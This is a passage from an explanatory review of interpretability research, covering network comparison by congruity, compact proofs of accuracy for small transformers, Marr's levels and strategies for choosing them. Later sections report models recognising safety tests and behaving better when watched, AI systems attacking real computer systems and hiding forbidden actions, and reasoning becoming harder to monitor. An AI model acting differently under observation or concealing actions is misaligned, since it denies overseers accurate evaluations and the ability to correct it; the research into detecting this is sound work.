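To test this, the method makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then measures how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. If two networks share an algorithm, each should be at least as close to the other as to its own variants. The score, called congruity, is near 1 if the comparison doesn't distinguish the two networks and 0 if a network's own variants are always closer.

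The researchers first tried the method on networks with known algorithms. The networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The researchers wrote six procedures for this task, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected broad similarities between procedures.

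They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, people could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one. However, two of the Pythia models were more similar to particular GPT-2 models than expected, and the researchers could not explain why.

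The comparison would distinguish Network A from Network B. Each network produces the same pattern for two inputs that produce different patterns in the other, so no map can turn either network's patterns into the other's.

This approach avoids choosing among several explanations of one network, but it still depends on assumptions about the map. According to the paper, if researchers allow every possible alignment, the sets of networks that fit different explanations can become impossible to tell apart, as the theorem implies. Researchers also have to identify which parts of a network don't matter before they can make the variants, and their choice of intervention can affect which parts they identify. High congruity between two networks also does not show which algorithm they share.

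## Which level should an explanation use

A coarse description leaves out details, any of which might matter on some input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure the effect of these omissions. It turns an explanation of a network into a mathematical proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value, then compares the length of the proof with how close that value is to the actual accuracy.

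### Compact proofs

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of all possible sequences.

The models share a simple procedure. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the sequence 7, 12, 10, 11 gives roughly these shares:

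| Number | Attention relative to 12 | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 72.6% |
| 11 | 0.29 | 21.1% |
| 10 | 0.084 | 6.1% |
| 7 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

The logit for 12 therefore gets the largest boost. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since removing the part of the attention that depends on position had almost no effect on accuracy. Copying is unreliable for roughly the seven smallest numbers, but only about 1 sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of those numbers.

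A proof has two parts. One is a program that calculates a number from a model's weights. The other is an argument, which people write once, that for any model with this design, the number can never exceed that model's accuracy. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the amount of computing the program needs.

A proof that runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences needs no explanation, and neither does an empty proof, which guarantees an accuracy of at least 0%. Explanations help with the proofs in between. For example, the head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can do no more harm than the worst of them alone. So if the model is right on every simpler sequence built from 7, 12, 10, 11, such as 7, 12, 7, 11 and 10, 12, 10, 11, it must also be right on the original. The program then needs to check only sequences with at most three different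 numbers (the largest, the last and one other).

Faster proofs rely on more of the explanation. Because the head attends little to numbers well below the largest, the program can assume that copying goes as badly as possible instead of checking each of them. This saves time, but the assumed worst case is usually worse than anything the model does.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
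|---|---|---|---|
| run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| the same, without the averaging trick below | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column gives an estimate of how many numbers someone would still need in order to specify the model's behaviour, if the assumptions behind the proof hold. Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer numbers unexplained, but they guarantee less.

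The last two rows show what understanding can add for the same amount of computation. An answer is right if the largest number's logit is higher than all the others. Suppose its lead over the next highest logit is the sum of two parts, and the largest number is either 20 or 40. For 20, the first part is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. For 40, the first part is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. The lead is always at least 9. But a program that finds the minimum of each part separately gets 0 (from 20) and −1 (from 40). These add up to −1, so the program can't prove that the answer is right.

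The averaging trick moves the average of the second part (10 or 0) into the first. The first part is now always 10 and the remainder is never below −1, so the guaranteed lead is 9 again. This works only if the second part depends mainly on the largest number. Gross and colleagues knew where to use the trick because they had learned from their explanation which parts of the model barely vary.

More accurate explanations also gave better guarantees. Some of the proofs replace the table of attention scores with a rank-one table that depends only on the size of each number. The closer this replacement was to the model's real table, the more the proof guaranteed. Among the proofs with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can use compact proofs to assess explanations of a network's mechanism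 produced by any method. In principle, researchers could compare explanations of the same network in terms of weights, neurons or whole layers.

Small errors limit the method because a proof must allow for their worst possible combination. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores, this worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up in practice. The proofs about modular addition had a similar problem. A weak guarantee can therefore mean either that an explanation is wrong, or that it is right about the main procedure but gives no way to bound the remaining noise. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases.

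### Marr's three levels

David Marr distinguished between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cash register. The problem it solves is addition. To add 89 and 12, it might work in decimal, starting from the right and carrying a 1, or it might use binary. Either procedure can run on gears or on a chip.

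| Level | Cash register | Network A | Llama, "six months after August" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | add the prices | tell whether two inputs differ | name the month |
| Procedure | add digits from the right and carry | "at least one, but not both" | add 6 and 8, then turn 14 into February |
| Physical realisation | gears or a chip | two hidden neurons, an output and their weights | 28 neurons for the addition, unknown for the conversion |

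Weights, neurons and layers all belong to the physical realisation and differ only in size, so they do not each correspond to a different one of these levels. A step in a procedure can involve one neuron or many. One neuron in Network A registers that both inputs are on, while in the modular-addition networks all the neurons of one frequency together double an angle. Networks A and B have the same parts in the same places and solve the same problem, but they follow different procedures.

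The word "physical" is also imprecise here. A network's weights are numbers that many kinds of chip can store, so an engineer might call the whole network software and only the chip physical.

Marr's three questions also apply to each part of a network. The neuron h2 in Network A solves the problem of detecting when both inputs are on. Its procedure is to add the inputs, subtract 1 and replace a negative result with 0. Its weights and bias implement this procedure. The dispute over the clock and the pizza arose partly because researchers asked about parts of different sizes.

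He et al. recommend that researchers state which level a claim is about. "This model can complete sentences grammatically" is about the problem. "It finds the subject, works out whether it is plural and chooses a matching verb" is about the procedure, and "these neurons encode whether the subject is plural" is about the realisation. Evidence that the neurons encode this doesn't establish that the model follows the procedure. He et al. note that biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone was not enough to explain the worm's behaviour.

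Deception shows how the questions differ. At the top level, researchers ask what counts as lying for an AI system and when lying would serve its purpose. At the level of procedure, they ask how a model combines representations of the truth and of an intention to deceive. At the bottom level, they ask which layers, neurons or attention heads contain these representations. He et al. (2024) found that most research had concentrated on the bottom level, though the top level is arguably primary.

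Knowing what problem a model was trained to solve can be enough to make surprising predictions about it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by McCoy and colleagues, who reasoned that because language models are trained to predict likely text, they should do better when the right answer is common text, even in tasks such as counting, where how common the answer is should make no difference. When the 2023 model GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if there were 30 letters but only 17% if there were 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in text. When it decoded a simple cipher, it was right 51% of the time if the answer was a likely sentence and 13% if the answer was an unlikely string of words.

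McCoy and colleagues didn't need access to GPT-4's weights to make this prediction, but the prediction doesn't show where in the network the preference for 30 arises or how to remove it. Ku and colleagues see such departures from the ideal answer as a guide to what needs explaining at lower levels. Another such departure is that GPT-4's estimates of the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it will not happen often don't add up to 1.

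### Different people need different explanations

Zednik argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that a network can be opaque only to a particular person, not in itself. This follows from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a system is opaque to people who don't know all the elements that matter for explaining its behaviour. Which elements matter depends on what each person has to do.

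Zednik's example is a program that estimates the risk of lending to someone. The bank teller who enters an applicant's details needs to know the right format for a date of birth. The employee who decides on the loan needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk, while the applicant wants to know which factors counted. A regulator needs to know whether the program breaks anti-discrimination laws, and the engineers need to know what to change if it does.

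None of these people can get what they need from the weights alone. Zednik observes that engineers usually have all the weights already and are often the first to ask for a better explanation. The methods also suit different questions, so one that satisfies an applicant may be of little use to an engineer.

An explanation's usefulness depends on who is asking, but its truth does not. If the program rejected an applicant because of her postcode, it would be false to tell her that her income was too low, even if that were easier to understand. Someone else may therefore need to check even the simplest explanation for the public at a lower level.

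Some purposes also require more than separate explanations of a network's parts. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that the usual strategy of explaining a system piece by piece fails to show how the whole system works, which people need to know to judge whether it is safe. They recommend that AI researchers coordinate different methods of discovery, as biologists do.

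### Looking for the network's own parts

Other researchers think some units are better than others no matter who is asking, because the network is organised into those units. They disagree about whether these units are pieces of the weights, as in parameter decomposition, or single neurons.

Cammarata gives a practical argument for using neurons in explanations. Researchers who study a network directly can watch data flow through its parts and have AI agents run many experiments on them. If they begin with hypothetical features instead, they must first train a second model to extract the features, and they usually end up studying that model rather than the original.

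In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. If so, how well an explanation fits a network depends on the network itself, not only on how helpful people find the explanation.

If a network has natural parts, different methods and settings should keep finding the same ones. Parameter decomposition did better than transcoders on one test of this kind, because the number of components it found barely depended on how many were available. But researchers have proposed both weight components and neurons as the natural parts. A weight component may feed many neurons, and each neuron may receive input from many components. If both predicted the effects of new interventions equally well, it would be hard to argue that either was the only correct way to divide the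 network.

The argument for natural parts would also matter much less in practice if people could not use those parts. Someone given a list of a quarter of a million neurons for a single token would still need a summary.

### Is there one true decomposition?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that there may be no single correct way to divide up a network. Its example is feature splitting, in which features divide as a dictionary grows. Splitting is a problem only if there is a correct number of features to find, though researchers often treat it as a problem to solve.

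Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and do not expect any one of these levels to be the single correct one. One researcher can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event in a brain circuit, while another explains it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Neither explanation is more real or more mechanistic than the other. The paper concludes that researchers should choose a way of decomposing a network by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, and that the best choice for controlling a model's outputs may differ from the best choice for detecting deception.

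The paper also rejects a sharp contrast between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms. A network's odd errors and the conditions under which it fails can rule out some of the procedures it might be using before anyone examines its internals. For example, the input (0.5, 0.5) distinguishes Network A from Network B.

A decomposition can still be bad under this kind of pluralism. For example, an arbitrary set of directions may reproduce every activation in a layer without helping anyone predict anything. Pluralism also doesn't make all feature splitting harmless. The stable number of components in parameter decomposition suggests that some splitting comes from the methods rather than from a real choice between levels. There would be little reason to choose a level by purpose if one decomposition proved best for control, prediction and detecting deception across many kinds of network.

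### Working from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a more drastic criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that years of mechanistic research have given little insight into how AI systems behave because the approach mistakenly assumes that understanding can be built up from the smallest mechanisms. They prefer to start with the large-scale patterns in a network.

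Some critics call mechanistic interpretability reductionist. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* replies that a mechanism can have parts of any size, so researchers looking for mechanisms don't have to start with the smallest parts. In practice, researchers disagree about where to start. One top-down approach, representation engineering, finds the pattern in a model's activations that represents a concept and then changes that pattern, without first tracing a circuit.

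Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a successful use of this kind of method. In Anthropic's usual safety tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had also become much better at recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared the activations from a single pair of prompts to find a direction for this awareness, then subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken far more research effort, did not produce a better direction.

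Subtracting a direction can have side effects, though. Google DeepMind's researchers see a core difficulty in checking that a change in behaviour comes from the model being less aware of the test. The 8% might partly reflect some other effect of the subtraction, and ruling this out could require looking at what the direction influences in later layers.

A top-down approach is weakest when a large-scale pattern suggests the wrong procedure, as Llama's circle of months does. If this happened often, especially in cases that matter for safety, it would be a strong reason not to rely on such patterns alone. If the patterns usually predicted the effects of interventions correctly, tracing detailed circuits would be worth the effort only in special cases.

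### Choosing a method by the problem

The Google DeepMind team no longer aims for a complete account of a network. It chooses a problem that matters for making future AI systems safe, then a measurable "proxy task" on current models, such as finding a goal that other researchers hid in a model. It tries the simplest methods first, including asking the model, reading its written reasoning and training a probe, and develops more complicated ones only if these fail.

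The team attributes this change partly to rapid progress in AI, since newer models show behaviour worth studying that earlier ones did not, such as recognising when they are being tested. It was also disappointed by how little progress it and others had made towards complete accounts. It gives the example of its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The researchers measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations with a given number of features. These scores improved, but nobody knew how much accuracy was enough or what a better score would let them do.

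Practical tasks were more informative. The team predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it has learned facts about a person. When researchers already knew what they were looking for, collecting examples of it and studying those directly usually worked better.

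Google DeepMind gives several reasons to doubt that a near-complete account is within reach. Autoencoders still make sizeable errors, networks compensate when researchers remove a part, and models increasingly work through many steps with outside tools. The team considers pursuing complete accounts one bet among several and does not ask everyone to stop.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that choosing research by its expected payoff steers people away from fundamental discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Both kinds of progress occur, so neither argument settles how to divide effort between them.

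Proxy tasks can also mislead. Google DeepMind's own example is a lie detector that works only when a model writes something like "I should lie now", so it would get a perfect score on a poorly designed test but miss real deception. The strategy would look worse if methods that did well on proxy tasks kept failing on the next generation of models, or if the methods that eventually worked came from basic research that researchers would not have chosen by using proxy tasks.

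### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks into understandable components and explain how those components work together. Much of the research on circuits and transcoders came from this programme. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), dated December 3, gives the team's new priorities as work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and the study of models at several levels of abstraction.

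One reason is that people may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out why a model did this, and its activations may contain evidence missing from its answers.

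Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text works well enough for Anthropic to use such tools in its monitoring. During the testing of Claude Opus 4.6, texts from Natural Language Autoencoders had already revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave these texts to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the texts did better than agents without them, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the model's training data.

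These tools describe whole activation vectors in text that a person can read quickly, but they leave out detail about neurons and weights. That is reasonable for a monitor that flags cases for further study. Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence, and their texts have so far been poor at showing which influence caused a mistake. An investigation into why a model attacked a real system needs that causal evidence. The team would have reason to return to more detailed accounts if such investigations repeatedly stalled until someone traced a circuit, and less reason if changing the concepts named in the texts reliably changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

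### Moving between levels

All these strategies depend on inferences from one level to another. Hu and colleagues argued in November 2026 that the field has many methods but no general logic for deciding what the results show. They propose that researchers ask in turn whether they have chosen the right unit, whether the network uses the information they found, what each part does with it, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same in other networks or conditions. After answering the last question, researchers may need to go back and choose a different unit. The proposal also has them ask at every stage how much the result depends on how they measured it.

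An experiment on mice shows why knowing what each part does is not enough. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. This activity alone doesn't show whether the halves work separately, back each other up, or need each other to work. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover in time. Each half can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one half would not have shown where the recovery came from, just as removing one of two duplicate neurons in Network A would not show that either can do the job.

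Hu and colleagues recommend testing a choice of level by looking at the levels next to it. If a neuron seems to represent something, researchers can check whether the rest of the layer also contains that information. In the brain's prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still read information about a task from the other neurons after excluding those that individually responded to it. Conversely, if the whole layer seems to matter, researchers can check whether a few neurons are enough to explain the behaviour.

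Some circuits keep the same procedure during training and in larger models, even though the attention heads and neurons involved change. For these circuits, a description of the procedure applies to more cases than a list of neurons does. But someone who wants to edit a particular model still needs to know which neurons that model uses.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues suggest treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating how uncertain it is, and comparing it with specific alternatives instead of asking only whether it looks plausible. The comparison could show that the evidence favours one level of description, or that several fit equally well and the choice between them needs some other justification.

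Neither proposal guarantees agreement. Méloux and colleagues describe a study from 2020 in which several groups of neuroscientists analysed the same brain scans to answer the same question and got different results. A similar study of a neural network could test the rules Hu and colleagues propose. If teams that followed the rules disagreed about the network's mechanism as much as teams that didn't, and predicted the effects of new interventions no better, the rules would not be solving the problem.
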